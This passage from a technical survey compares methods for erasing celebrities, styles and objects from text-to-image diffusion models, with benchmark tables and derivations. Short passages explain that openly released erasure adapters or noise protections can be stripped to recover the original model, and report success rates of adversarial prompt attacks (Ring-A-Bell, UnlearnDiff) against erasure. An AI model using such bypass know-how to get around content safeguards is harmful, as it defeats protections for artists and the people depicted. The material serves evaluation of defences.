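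This gate partly opens when a prompt shares only a first name with an erased person. If each first and last name is one token, a prompt for Jennifer Connelly contains half of "Jennifer Lopez", so the Lopez adapter acts at half strength or more. Adapters for three erased people named Jennifer would together act at one and a half times the strength of one fully active adapter. The formula also has no threshold below which a gate closes, so if 100 unrelated adapters each had a gate of 0.2, their combined strength would equal that of 20 fully active ones.

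As a second safeguard, the method samples other concepts during training, favouring those unlike the target, and penalises any change in the model's output for them. It therefore needs no retain set.

Lyu and colleagues erased one, two and then three cartoon characters and compared SPM with the 2023 fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues. The table shows how often a classifier no longer assigned Snoopy pictures to Snoopy, and the FID between the edited and original models' pictures for two concepts that nobody meant to change:

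| Erased characters | Snoopy no longer recognised: SPM | Fine-tuning | Pikachu FID: SPM | Fine-tuning | "Legislator" FID: SPM | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 20% | 78% | 18.6 | 72.2 | 7.4 | 55.2 |
| Snoopy, Mickey | 21% | 67% | 26.7 | 114.3 | 16.0 | 64.7 |
| Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob | 26% | 60% | 33.2 | 137.2 | 20.7 | 74.0 |

SPM changed the other concepts far less, and its erasure of Snoopy didn't weaken as the list grew. But its side effects grew with every adapter, even for unrelated concepts such as pictures of legislators, so the gates reduce interference without removing it. On everyday captions, FID stayed within 0.02 of the unedited model's.

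By this measure, SPM also erased much less. The longer version, *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), shows that both safeguards contribute to the weaker erasure. Without them, 79% of Mickey pictures no longer counted as Mickey, and Snoopy's FID was 103.5. With both, those figures fell to 13.5% and 31.3. Lyu and colleagues argue from sample pictures that Mickey is gone either way, and that weakening the safeguards mostly alters backgrounds. They also show pictures from a model with 20 Disney characters erased, but report no scores for it. Minnie starts to fade when Mickey is erased, which is a known failure.

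### One adapter for a family of concepts

Erasing more concepts increases the risk of damaging the category they share. A model with many celebrities erased, for example, may have trouble drawing any person. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SuPLoRA, which groups similar targets under a parent concept, such as jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and trains one adapter per group. A clustering algorithm forms the groups, and a language model names each parent.

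SuPLoRA protects the parent by fixing the matrix D before training and training only B. It chooses D so that Dp = 0 for the main directions p in the text vectors that describe the parent. The output for those directions therefore stays the same whatever values B takes, as with SPEED's null-space edit. Training lowers attention to the targets, as in MACE, and also requires the model to keep denoising the rest of each picture correctly. A least-squares step then merges the group adapters, so the guarantee for the parent is no longer exact in the final model.

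Tu and colleagues tested it on 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four sexual terms, all erased from one model. The first two columns give the share of erased concepts that classifiers still recognised, and the next two the share of retained ones:

| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Retained celebrities | Retained objects | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 3,379 MB |
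| SPM | 10.0% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 218 MB |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 198 MB |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 154 MB |

SuPLoRA best balanced erasure and retention, but it still did considerable damage. Before any erasure, the classifiers recognised about 87% of the celebrities and 97% of the objects, so SuPLoRA reduced recognition of the retained objects by about a third. SPM left most of the objects it was meant to erase recognisable, which is consistent with the weak erasure reported in its own paper.

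Grouping did little to reduce interference. When Tu and colleagues used one adapter per concept but kept the rest of the method, average accuracy on retained concepts fell only from 72.9% to 72.5%. The main benefit of grouping was reducing storage for the adapters from 28.5 to 7.1 MB, since the 64 targets form only 16 groups. Most of that reduction comes from putting all 30 celebrities under "person" and nine birds under "bird", because eight of the object groups contain a single target.

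Fixing D helped more, but perhaps mainly because it gave the adapter less freedom. The CLIP score for pictures of the parent concepts was 25.19 with an ordinary LoRA and 26.08 with a random D that stayed fixed during training. Using the D designed to protect the parent raised it only another 0.13, to 26.21.

### Damage across unrelated domains

The same paper found that after MACE erased 10 objects, classifiers recognised 92.9% of the retained objects. Erasing 10 more objects lowered this to 79.9%. Erasing 10 celebrities instead lowered it to 81.3%, so erasing celebrities harmed the retained objects almost as much as erasing more objects did. When MACE erased 20 objects and 20 celebrities, recognition fell to 59.1%, compared with 73.9% for SuPLoRA.

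This is surprising because erasure usually harms similar concepts most. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) merged adapters for six artistic styles by plain averaging. The erasures succeeded 88% of the time, and accuracy was 66% on other styles but 99% on concepts other than styles. That method changes a different part of the model, and six adapters may be too few for broader damage to appear. Tu and colleagues didn't test the celebrities without the objects, so we can't tell from their figures whether the two kinds of damage add up or amplify each other.

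### Keeping adapters separate

An engineer can also store the adapters separately and switch on only those that a prompt requires. In *DyME*, Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) compute a noise prediction with each active adapter and average the predictions. They found that adapters for similar concepts change the cross-attention outputs in similar directions, while the changes for dissimilar concepts are closer to orthogonal. *Z-Erase* (2026) argues that its adapters' updates stay relatively orthogonal and therefore merges them directly, but its main experiments erase one concept at a time.

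DyME therefore penalises overlap during training, both between the changes that two adapters make to the output and between their weights. When prompts named two targets, at least one remained in 40% of the pictures without these penalties and in 2% with them. With five targets, the figures were 58.5% and 6%. But orthogonality wasn't enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues kept the penalties but merged the adapters' weights or alternated between adapters during denoising, a target remained in 53% of the pictures on average.

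DyME's perfect preservation of other concepts is less informative. No adapter is active when a prompt names no target, so its scores on those concepts exactly match the unedited model's. The test doesn't measure how often a real system would activate the wrong adapter or miss a disguised request.

Pictures with several targets are also harder than the usual tests, which erase many concepts but draw only one per picture. *Mosaic* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested scenes with several cartoon characters in the newer model FLUX. A version of MACE adapted to FLUX had a success rate of 29%. The paper's method reached 55% by applying each adapter only in the part of the picture where it changes the prediction most.

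### Costs, and changing the list later

Published training times are too inconsistent to rank these methods, and they can't all measure the same thing. Lyu and colleagues report 1.2 GPU-hours for one SPM adapter, which would come to about 77 GPU-hours for 64 concepts. Tu and colleagues list 20 minutes for SPM on 64 concepts, the same as for MACE and close to the 18 minutes for SuPLoRA. They also list 218 minutes for UCE, whose developers report less than one minute.

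The practical differences are clearer:

| | MACE | SPM | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage per concept, from the 64-concept test | 3.1 MB | 3.4 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Adding a concept | Train an adapter and merge again | Train an adapter | Retrain the group's adapter and merge again |
| Withdrawing a concept | Merge again without it | Remove its adapter | Retrain the group's adapter and merge again |
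| Extra time per picture | None | 0.15 seconds per adapter | None |

SPM slows image generation only slightly when it erases a few concepts. With 20 adapters, a picture takes 6 seconds instead of 3, and at the same rate 100 adapters would take 18 seconds. But an adapter trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also works on many models derived from it. Lyu and colleagues estimate that erasing 20 concepts from five models takes 24.5 GPU-hours with SPM and 70 with the fine-tuning method, which must be repeated for each model. The transfer isn't always complete, and in one derived model they had to double the strength of the adapter against nudity.

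Changing MACE's list is harder than it looks in the table. Its adapters build on weights that the first step has already edited for the whole list, so adding a name changes the weights under the old adapters. Retraining all of them would be the safe choice. Two methods from September 2026 avoid keeping one adapter per concept. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) trains a shared adapter for up to 50 people or styles, and *HyperErase* (2026) trains a network that generates a new adapter for each prompt.

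SPM adapters are easy to remove, which is also a weakness if the developer releases the model openly. Anyone with the files can leave the adapters out and recover the original model, whereas MACE and SuPLoRA build the erasure into the weights.

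## Erasing concepts one after another

Most of the erasures so far started from a complete list of concepts. In practice, an artist may object one month and an actor may invoke a privacy law the next. Each time, the developer has to edit a model that already contains earlier edits.

As with facts in a language model, a joint edit can correct for overlap between its targets, while a sequential edit accounts for only the newest target and the retain set, so it can disturb anything else, including people erased earlier. Suppose the first edit gives Tom Cruise's text vector c₁ the output W₀a, where W₀ is the original weight matrix and a is the text vector of the anchor, "person". If the second edit changes the weights by Δ₂, the output for c₁ becomes W₀a + Δ₂c₁. After 99 further edits, the output contains 99 such errors, and the picture may show neither Tom Cruise nor an ordinary person. The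 output for "person" can drift too, so later edits may redirect their targets to a different output from the one the first edit used.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sculpting Memory* that fine-tuning a model to remove a new concept can also restore one erased earlier. How often this happens is hard to measure, because a model that has collapsed and produces only noise can't draw the old concept either.

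### Collapse within twelve requests

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared sequential and joint erasure. They used a version of Stable Diffusion that generates 60 styles and 20 kinds of object with over 98% accuracy, according to purpose-built classifiers. They erased 12 styles in random order and, in a separate run, 12 kinds of object. After each erasure request, they tested the model on 12 other styles and 8 other kinds of object.

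The main erasure method was Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat a target concept like its anchor concept. In the sequential runs, each request started from the previously edited model. In the joint runs, each request started from the original weights and erased all the targets so far together.

The first request did little harm in either case. With more sequential requests, the targets stayed erased, but the model quickly lost the styles and objects it should have kept. After 12 requests it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Joint erasure preserved much more. Lee and colleagues also saw a collapse after erasing only six celebrities, and again when they used a different eraser on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

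They trace the collapse to parameter drift, the distance |θₙ − θ₀| between the original weights θ₀ and the weights θₙ after n requests. Drift grew steeply in the sequential runs but stayed nearly constant in the joint runs, however many targets there were. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the sequential model still drifted much further in a control experiment where both methods took 2,100 training steps to erase six concepts.

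To explain why drift should cause damage, Lee and colleagues approximate the loss L on retained concepts near the original weights and derive

|L(θₙ) − L(θ₀)| ≤ |∇L| · |θₙ − θ₀| + ½ |H| · |θₙ − θ₀|²,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, both at θ₀. This is only an upper bound. A small drift should do little damage, but a large drift need not do any, because the weights could move in directions that don't matter. The approximation is also least reliable when the drift is large, which is the case it needs to explain.

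It is still unclear why joint training causes so little drift. One clue is that when Lee and colleagues erased different targets with the same anchor, the weight changes were highly correlated. Correlated changes, like overlapping steering vectors, add up faster than orthogonal ones. However, each edit started from the original weights, and successive edits may behave differently.

### Starting over, or restraining each step

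When erasure requires training, starting over at every request takes a lot of compute. In the control experiment, erasing one to six concepts from the original weights took 300, 400, 800, 700, 1,300 and 2,100 steps. A developer who started over at each of the six requests would need 5,600 steps in total, compared with 2,100 for sequential erasure, and the difference grows as more concepts are added.

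Lee and colleagues therefore tried several ways to limit drift during sequential erasure. The simplest penalizes the difference between the new weights and those from the previous request. Selective fine-tuning multiplies each weight by its gradient to find the weights that matter most for the new erasure, and updates only those. Model merging erases each concept in a separate copy of the original model, keeps the largest weight changes and averages them. All of these reduced drift and preserved more of the other concepts, and merging preserved them best overall.

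None of them protected similar concepts as well as dissimilar ones. After the researchers erased the style "Abstractionism", the other styles whose text vectors were closest to it lost the most accuracy. They then tried removing the part of each training gradient g that affects related concepts:

g ← g − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀg.

A language model lists related concepts, and their text vectors form the columns of C. Gradient projection applies the null-space idea behind SPEED to training steps instead of a formula. It preserved similar concepts best. When the targets were objects, it preserved dissimilar concepts slightly less well than merging and selective fine-tuning did. Merging also did better overall in Stable Diffusion XL. Combining gradient projection with one of the other methods improved the results.

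Lee and colleagues gradually moved the weights from the original model to an edited one and found that the target concept stayed visible until some threshold, then abruptly disappeared. A merged model that includes too little of one erasure may therefore not erase that concept at all. Averaging results over many concepts can hide this failure.

Success with 12 requests also doesn't guarantee success with 100. When Wu and colleagues used gradient projection with Concept Ablation to erase 100 celebrities one by one, the resulting model couldn't draw any celebrity recognisably, even the 100 it should have kept. They didn't test adding merging or selective fine-tuning, which might have helped.

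### Using the previous model as a teacher

George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Distill, Forget, Repeat*, freeze a copy of the model before each erasure request and train the new model to imitate it. To erase Lionel Messi, they use a language model to rewrite "Lionel Messi greets cheering supporters" as "A child greets cheering supporters". The new model then learns to respond to the first prompt as the frozen model responds to the second. To preserve other concepts, they generate images for 150 prompts with the frozen model and train the new model to denoise them as the frozen model does. The training also penalises changes to the weights.

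They erased ten very different concepts in sequence, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, dogs and Van Gogh's style. A model that can read images judged whether each picture contained the concept in question:

| Training after ten requests | Erased concepts absent | Related concepts present | Unrelated concepts present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure only | 94% | 28% | 56% |
| With imitation on retained prompts | 95% | 65% | 75% |
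| With the weight penalty | 82% | 59% | 74% |
| With both | 86% | 81% | 85% |

The full method preserved unrelated concepts well compared with the unedited model, which scored 89% on them. The weight penalty makes the model harder to change, which helps retention but weakens erasure.

Always using the same replacement, such as a cat for a dog, preserved other concepts slightly better, but letting the language model choose a replacement to suit each prompt erased the targets more thoroughly.

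A longer sequence of requests could be a problem because each model learns from the one before it, so any loss becomes part of the standard for the next request. The full method kept about 96% of the original accuracy on unrelated concepts after ten requests. If losses continued at the same rate, it would keep about 63% after 100.

Sculpting Memory also uses the previous model as a teacher, but it updates only some of the weights and changes which ones during training. After Li, Xiao and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, a classifier still recognised 8% of the pictures, compared with 17.5% when the selection of weights was fixed. The new model imitates the teacher only on prompts for the replacement, such as "fish" for a tench, so the teacher has a narrower role than in George and colleagues' method. This should keep the replacement stable, but it doesn't directly protect other concepts.

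Later tests are consistent with this limitation. Lee and colleagues found that Sculpting Memory started out much better than Concept Ablation but had also collapsed by the 12th request. In Wu and colleagues' test with 100 celebrities, Sculpting Memory lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions only from 26.5 to 25.3, but just 0.3% of the portraits of people it was meant to retain were recognisable.

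The evidence on whether erased concepts return is mixed. George and colleagues report that some existing methods let them reappear after three to five requests. Sample pictures in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) show no erased style returning during later requests.

### How the errors add up

CEASE, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, is based on a formula for the errors that accumulate over many edits. It uses SPEED's closed-form edit on one target at a time. Each such edit changes a weight matrix by a column vector times a row vector, so the change has rank one:

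Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ.

For a text vector c, the number βᵢᵀc gives how strongly c triggers edit i, and αᵢ is the direction in which the edit then moves the output. After N edits, the output for c has moved by Σ αᵢ(βᵢᵀc). The squared length of this change is

Σᵢ (βᵢᵀc)² |αᵢ|² + Σ_{i≠j} (βᵢᵀc)(βⱼᵀc)(αᵢᵀαⱼ).

The first sum has N terms, one for each edit, and the second has N(N − 1), one for each ordered pair of edits. For 100 edits, the sums have 100 and 9,900 terms.

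As with summed steering vectors, overlap makes the total grow much faster. If each of 100 edits alone moves the output for c by a distance of 1, together they move it by 10 when the movements are orthogonal, but by about 46 when their mean cosine is 0.2. The pairwise terms can also be negative and cancel, so the squared distance can grow with N² but doesn't have to.

All of this change is unwanted for a prompt unrelated to any target. For an erased target, Wu and colleagues subtract the squared change that the target's own edit was meant to make.

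They then separate the part of the error that comes from the shared anchor. Any text vector can be written as c = sa + c⊥, where s measures how much of the anchor's vector a it contains and c⊥ is orthogonal to a. Let tᵢ = βᵢᵀa be how strongly the anchor triggers edit i, rᵢ = βᵢᵀc⊥ how strongly the rest of the prompt does, and gᵢⱼ = αᵢᵀαⱼ the overlap between the output directions of two edits. The squared change becomes

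s² Σ tᵢtⱼgᵢⱼ + 2s Σ tᵢrⱼgᵢⱼ + Σ rᵢrⱼgᵢⱼ,

where each sum runs over all i and j, including i = j. The first two sums exist only because edits aimed at celebrities also respond to the word "person". Since every edit uses the same anchor, these errors can build up on any prompt whose text vector overlaps with it.

### Removing the two sources

The anchor constraint requires Δᵢa = 0 for every edit, so every tᵢ is zero and the first two sums vanish for all prompts. SPEED already fixes the output for the empty prompt in this way, so CEASE only has to add the anchor to the same constraint. The output for "person" also stays at its original value, so the hundredth celebrity has the same replacement as the first.

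The second constraint reduces the overlap between output directions. CEASE adds up all past weight changes, finds the main output directions of the total, and removes them from the new edit:

Δᵢ ← (I − UUᵀ)Δᵢ,

where the columns of U are those directions. If the new edit's output direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, every pairwise gᵢⱼ is zero. Only Σ rᵢ²|αᵢ|² remains, which has N terms. The method needs to store only the total change and not each past edit.

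In practice, CEASE removes only the strongest past directions, and only when earlier edits substantially affect the new target, so some pairwise terms remain. Removing part of an edit can also remove part of the intended erasure. Even if both constraints worked perfectly, the total change would still grow with the square root of N if the errors were of similar size.

### A hundred celebrities, one at a time

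Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in sequence while retaining 100 others. A model that can read images tried to name the person in each portrait. They measured FID between the edited and unedited models' pictures for 1,000 everyday captions:

| Method | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
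| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 | – |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| With the orthogonality constraint | 1.5% | 63.7% | 25.54 | 59.7 |
| With the anchor constraint | 3.5% | 65.2% | 26.23 | 48.6 |
| With both (CEASE) | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the anchor constraint. It lowers FID by 59 points on its own, the orthogonality constraint lowers it by 48, and the two together by only 61. The interaction term is 45 points, so their effects overlap heavily. This may be because gᵢⱼ also appears in the anchor terms of the derivation, so making the output directions orthogonal removes much of the error from the anchor. Once the anchor constraint has removed those terms completely, orthogonality has little left to improve.

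CEASE erases slightly less thoroughly than SPEED. Wu and colleagues argue that CEASE still works because it produces a coherent picture of someone else, while SPEED's pictures of erased people often degenerate. A judge can't name anyone in a picture of noise, so part of SPEED's advantage on this measure may not reflect better erasure.

That explanation doesn't work for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. SPEED barely damaged everyday pictures in that model even after 100 sequential edits, with an FID of 42 compared with 38 for CEASE. But 34% of the erased people remained recognisable with CEASE, compared with 12% with SPEED. SPEED also preserved slightly more of the retained people, 72% against 70%. CEASE therefore has a lower harmonic mean of erasure and retention than SPEED in version 2.1 (68% against 79%), although it has a higher one in version 1.4 (78% against 70%).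 The constraints seem worthwhile mainly when sequential edits would otherwise damage the model badly.

Results also vary with the type of concept. For 100 artistic styles in version 1.4, the FID on everyday captions was 189 with SPEED and 50 with CEASE. But CEASE was not very selective, because the CLIP score fell by 4.9 points for the erased styles and by 2.5 points for the retained ones. For 100 objects and characters, SPEED did less damage, and CEASE lowered the FID only from 78 to 62, while the share of erased concepts that a classifier still recognised rose from 6% to 12%.

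In the celebrity test in version 1.4, UCE left none of the retained people recognisable and had an FID of 241. George and colleagues found the opposite problem over their ten requests, where UCE preserved the model but hardly erased anything. In version 2.1, it left 47% of Wu and colleagues' erased celebrities recognisable. As with joint erasure, UCE's results depend heavily on the model and settings.

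### What measured interference can predict

Wu and colleagues also measured the accumulated change in the value outputs after each celebrity edit. With SPEED, the change grew steadily for everyday captions, "person" and a prompt naming Tom Cruise. With CEASE, it was smaller for all three and stayed near zero for "person", as the anchor constraint requires.

Less measured interference doesn't always mean better pictures. UCE ended with slightly less interference than CEASE on everyday captions, but its pictures were far worse. One likely reason is that the measurement covers only the value matrices, while UCE also edits the keys. Several other methods also had less measured interference than CEASE but worse pictures. The derivation may explain how repeated SPEED edits cause damage, but measuring the total change doesn't replace looking at the pictures.

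For SPEED, the Tom Cruise curve rises sharply during the final edits. At each point, the measure subtracts only the latest edit's contribution, so in the edits after Tom Cruise's own, the intended change to him counts as interference. If the edits followed the alphabetical list from the earlier celebrity tests, he was 94th, and his own erasure, rather than a late collapse, could account for much of the rise.

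### Sequential and joint erasure compared

Comparing these results with the joint SPEED edit by Li and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much damage comes from handling the requests separately. Because the two studies used different recognition systems, the second column gives recognition of retained people as a share of the unedited model's rate:

| Method | Recognition preserved | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
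|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED, jointly | 95% | 26.22 | 45.0 |
| SPEED, one at a time | 77% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| CEASE, one at a time | 93% | 26.24 | 46.2 |

On these figures, CEASE almost eliminates the extra damage from sequential erasure. The studies used the same anchor, sampler settings and number of captions. But Li and colleagues treated only directions with singular values below 0.0001 as free to edit, while Wu and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1. The small errors that the higher cut-off allows could add up over 100 edits. Wu and colleagues also turned off SPEED's filtering of the retain set. Some of the increase in FID from 45 to 107 may therefore come from these differences in settings. Running the joint edit with Wu and colleagues' settings would show how much.

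For closed-form methods, a developer who still has the original weights may not need sequential editing. SPEED erases all 100 celebrities jointly in 5 seconds, while a single CEASE request takes about 13 seconds. Recomputing the joint edit whenever a name arrives would be fast and would prevent errors from accumulating across requests. Another option is the sequential update for editing facts in language models, which gives exactly the joint solution. UCE solves the same kind of least-squares problem, so that update should work for it too, but it would also reproduce the damage UCE does when it erases all the concepts together.

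The order of requests made little difference to CEASE. Over five random orders of the 100 celebrities, FID on everyday captions averaged 46.3 (standard deviation 0.7) and the CLIP score averaged 26.22 (standard deviation 0.05). Wu and colleagues didn't repeat this test for the other methods. Their averages could also hide a difference between celebrities erased early, whose erasure has to survive up to 99 later edits, and those erased near the end.

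## From a hundred concepts to thousands

A public image service might have to block thousands of names, and a method that works for 100 may not work for that many. SPEED kept 95% of the original recognition rate for retained celebrities after 100 joint erasures. If every further hundred reduced the rate by the same proportion, 2,000 erasures would leave 36% of the original. Capacity is also limited, because a linear edit in Stable Diffusion 1.4 can treat at most 768 independent text vectors exactly. A longer list also makes it more likely that a concept outside it is close to one being erased.

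Few published methods have erased many more than 100 concepts. Image quality under UCE had collapsed by the time 500 artists were erased. EMCID (2024), a closed-form method, edits up to 1,000 concepts, while Forget-It-All (2026) masks neurons instead. In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) erased 2,072 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 fictional characters.

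### A cloud of vectors for each concept

A name's text vector changes with the sentence around it. ETC, the method of Seo and colleagues, starts by mapping this variation. They put each name into 2,582 sentences written by a language model, such as one about lighting a small fire on a snowy path, and recorded the vector of the name's last token. These vectors vary in only a few directions, so 32 numbers are enough to describe each one. ETC then fits a probability distribution to the resulting cloud:

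p(z) = Σ πᵢ t(z | μᵢ, Σᵢ, ν), summed over i = 1 to 4.

Each of the four parts is a Student's t-distribution with weight πᵢ, centre μᵢ and spread Σᵢ. Setting ν = 2 gives each part heavier tails than a normal distribution, so it allows for more unusual vectors.

Vectors from the dense inner part of the cloud are used as examples of the concept. Vectors from the thin outer part are used as examples of what the eraser must leave unchanged, so ETC needs no retain set. For 50 celebrities, a boundary enclosing 90% of the probability left 0.2% of the erased people and 89.4% of the retained people recognisable. At 99.9%, recognition of the retained people fell to 82.5%. At 70%, 2.3% of the erased people remained recognisable. For the list of 2,072, Seo and colleagues tightened the boundary to 80%, which gives each concept a smaller region.

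Replacing the heavy-tailed distributions with normal ones weakened the erasure and left 9% of the 50 erased celebrities recognisable, probably because vectors from the outer part still produced pictures of the target and the training protected them. Training also has to leave random noise vectors unchanged. Without this step, the erasure got worse and everyday pictures matched their captions less well.

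### A replacement who is nobody in particular

Where other methods send every celebrity to "person", ETC builds a separate replacement for each target. For Chris Evans it merges the clouds of Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth, then looks for the affine map T(z) = Az + b that minimises

W₂(T(P), Q),

where P is the target's distribution, Q is the merged one, and W₂ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

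Suppose the vectors had only one dimension, with the three replacement actors at 0, 3 and 12. Unrestricted transport would split the target's cloud into three parts and send each to a different actor. An affine map can only shift and stretch the cloud, and the best one always sends its centre to the average of the merged cloud. Here that average is 5, which matches none of the actors, so the model draws an unfamiliar face. Averaging also shortens vectors, so ETC scales the results back to the target's original length.

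In the test with 50 celebrities, these replacements raised recognition of retained people from 86.5% to 89.4%, compared with mapping every target to "a person". That fits CEASE's analysis of sequential edits, in which a shared anchor caused much of the accumulated error. But a single replacement for each target scored as well as three. Merging three is meant to avoid putting another real person in the erased person's place, a substitution that none of these scores would penalise.

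### One nonlinear module for the whole list

The trained part of ETC is a module M that adds a correction to each text vector before the vector reaches the matrix W that passes it to the image network. Training minimises

|W(f + M(f)) − Wf′|² + λ|W(g + M(g)) − Wg|²,

where f is a vector of the target, f′ its replacement and g a vector to leave alone.

If M were linear, it would give a mixture of two targets the same mixture of their corrections, and it would be subject to the limit of 768. A nonlinear module can limit its response to a small region around each target. For example, a correction multiplied by max(0, cosine − 0.8) acts on the target but not on a vector whose cosine similarity with it is 0.6. When 50 celebrities were erased, a linear module of the same size left 7.9% of them recognisable, compared with 0.2% for ETC's nonlinear module.

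For the longest list, the module has 16 small networks and a router that picks 12 of them for each token. Because the router activates most of the networks every time, and uses them about equally for celebrities, styles and characters, it isn't looking up a separate erasure for each concept. At 50 concepts, one nonlinear network of equal size did almost as well (0.5% of erased and 88.8% of retained people were recognised). Seo and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison at 2,072 concepts, where the router might matter more.

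To stop people from deleting the module, the method adds noise to W and trains the module to undo it. Without the module, a face-recognition program identified only 7% of the retained celebrities. The noise protects a model only while its original weights are secret. Those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are public, so anyone can download them and put the original W back.

### Scores at 50, 515 and 2,072 concepts

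Seo and colleagues tested three list lengths, but the model, the mix of concepts or the judge changes between them, so the results don't form one curve. The table gives the share of pictures in which the judge still found the concept:

| | 50 concepts | 515 concepts | 2,072 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Judge | Face recognition | People | People |
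| Erased celebrities | 0.2% | 23% | 10% |
| Retained celebrities | 89% | 73% | 69% |
| Erased styles | – | 28% | 13% |
| Retained styles | – | 74% | 72% |
| Erased characters | – | 12% | 13% |
| Retained characters | – | 69% | 72% |
| CLIP score on COCO | 31.17 | – | 31.28 |

Erasing 2,072 concepts left everyday pictures almost unchanged. Their FID was 13.96, compared with 14.04 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a CLIP score of 31.34. Any damage is to concepts similar to the targets. This test is stricter than those of MACE and SPEED because the retained concepts were neither protected nor used as replacements.

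Human and model judges disagreed about how much erasure damaged similar concepts. The human participants saw the unedited model's picture beside the edited one and said whether the concept was still there. SAFREE, which filters prompts at run time, can serve as a rough control because it erased almost nothing from this list. People found the concept in 90% of SAFREE's pictures of retained celebrities but only 69% of ETC's, which suggests a real loss. A model that can read images judged the same pictures and scored ETC higher, finding the concept in 96% of its pictures and 89% of SAFREE's.

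The human figures are also imprecise. The 8,120 responses cover six methods, three kinds of concept, and both erased and retained concepts. If they are spread evenly, each percentage rests on about 226 pictures and has a margin of error of around 6 points. With fewer than one picture for every four erased celebrities, the test can't show which ones the model can still generate. For the 515 concepts, the combined score printed for styles doesn't match its two parts, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

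The other methods did worse on the long list. CPE, a 2025 method that attaches a small nonlinear module with its own gate for each concept, came closest:

| 2,072 concepts | Erased celebrities present | Retained celebrities present | CLIP score on COCO | Hours to prepare | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 40% | 47% | 18.24 | 80.7 | 5.61 |
| CPE | 16% | 54% | 30.64 | 241.7 | 7.03 |
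| ETC | 10% | 69% | 31.28 | 8.3 | 6.17 |

The image-reading model again gave partly different results. It detected 2% of the erased celebrities in CPE's pictures and 15% in ETC's, although ETC still had the better balance of erasure and retention.

### Running costs and reworded prompts

Preparing ETC on one GPU takes 5.6 hours for fitting the distributions and making training data, and 2.8 hours for training. (The paper gives a total of 7.37 hours, but the parts add up to 8.34.) MACE merges its changes into the weights, so its 5.61 seconds should be close to the unedited model's time, and ETC takes about 10% longer.

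The module for 2,072 concepts has 75 million parameters, about 7.6% of the model's size, while the one for 50 celebrities has 5.5 million. The module is only 14 times as large for a list 41 times as long, which is the main saving over a separate adapter for each concept. However, all the concepts share the module, so adding a concept presumably means retraining it.

In their test with 2,072 concepts, Seo and colleagues varied the sentences, but every prompt contained the concept's name. They report no test of prompts that describe a concept without naming it, so it is unknown whether the model would still draw an erased actor if a prompt described him by his films. The closest evidence comes from a separate ETC module trained only to remove explicit content. On prompts that often don't mention nudity, a detector found 14 exposed body parts with this module, compared with 362 for the unedited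 model and 91 when the researchers mapped words directly to words instead of modelling clouds.

Deliberate attacks did better. Ring-A-Bell, which writes prompts that evoke the erased concept indirectly, succeeded 1.4% of the time, but UnlearnDiff, which optimises prompts using access to the model, succeeded 53% of the time. Adding a stage of training against attacks cut UnlearnDiff's success rate to 29% but raised training and sampling time from 0.35 to 3.3 hours. It is still unknown whether a module that also handles 2,000 other concepts would resist attacks equally well.

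### What "five times more" means for ScaPre

Deng and colleagues report that ScaPre, which they presented at ICLR 2026, can erase up to five times more concepts than the best baseline at acceptable quality, but the longest list they tested has 50 concepts.

ScaPre's closed-form edit computes a new weight matrix W from

BW + WA = VCᵀ,

where the columns of C are the targets' text vectors and those of V are the desired outputs. A holds the penalties on directions that the targets use or share, and the diagonal matrix B holds one weight for each output. To set these weights, Deng and colleagues measure how much each output reveals about the presence of a target:

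MI = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z)p(y))].

Here z records whether the output exceeds a threshold, and y records whether the prompt contains a target. If half the prompts contain a target and the output exceeds the threshold for exactly those prompts, MI is log 2, or 0.69. If the output exceeds the threshold equally often with and without a target, MI is zero. The final pull towards the original matrix compares WWᵀ with its original value.

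The printed formulas can't be the whole method. Deng and colleagues write that V is often zero, but then the only solution is W = 0, which would erase everything. Their final step doesn't fix this, because it leaves a zero matrix at zero. The working version may solve for a change to the weights instead.

In their tests, quality declined steadily as more objects were erased. The CLIP score on everyday captions was 31.43 for the unedited model, 31.04 after 5 erasures, 30.45 after 10, 30.24 after 20 and 29.41 after 50. Accuracy on concepts meant to be kept fell from 85% after 5 erasures to 72% after 50.

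Deng and colleagues don't give a cut-off for "acceptable". They point to curves of CLIP score and FID on which the baselines drop quickly. The factor of five would fit if "acceptable" meant losing about 2 points, because ScaPre's score after 50 erasures is almost the same as UCE's score of 29.45 after 10.

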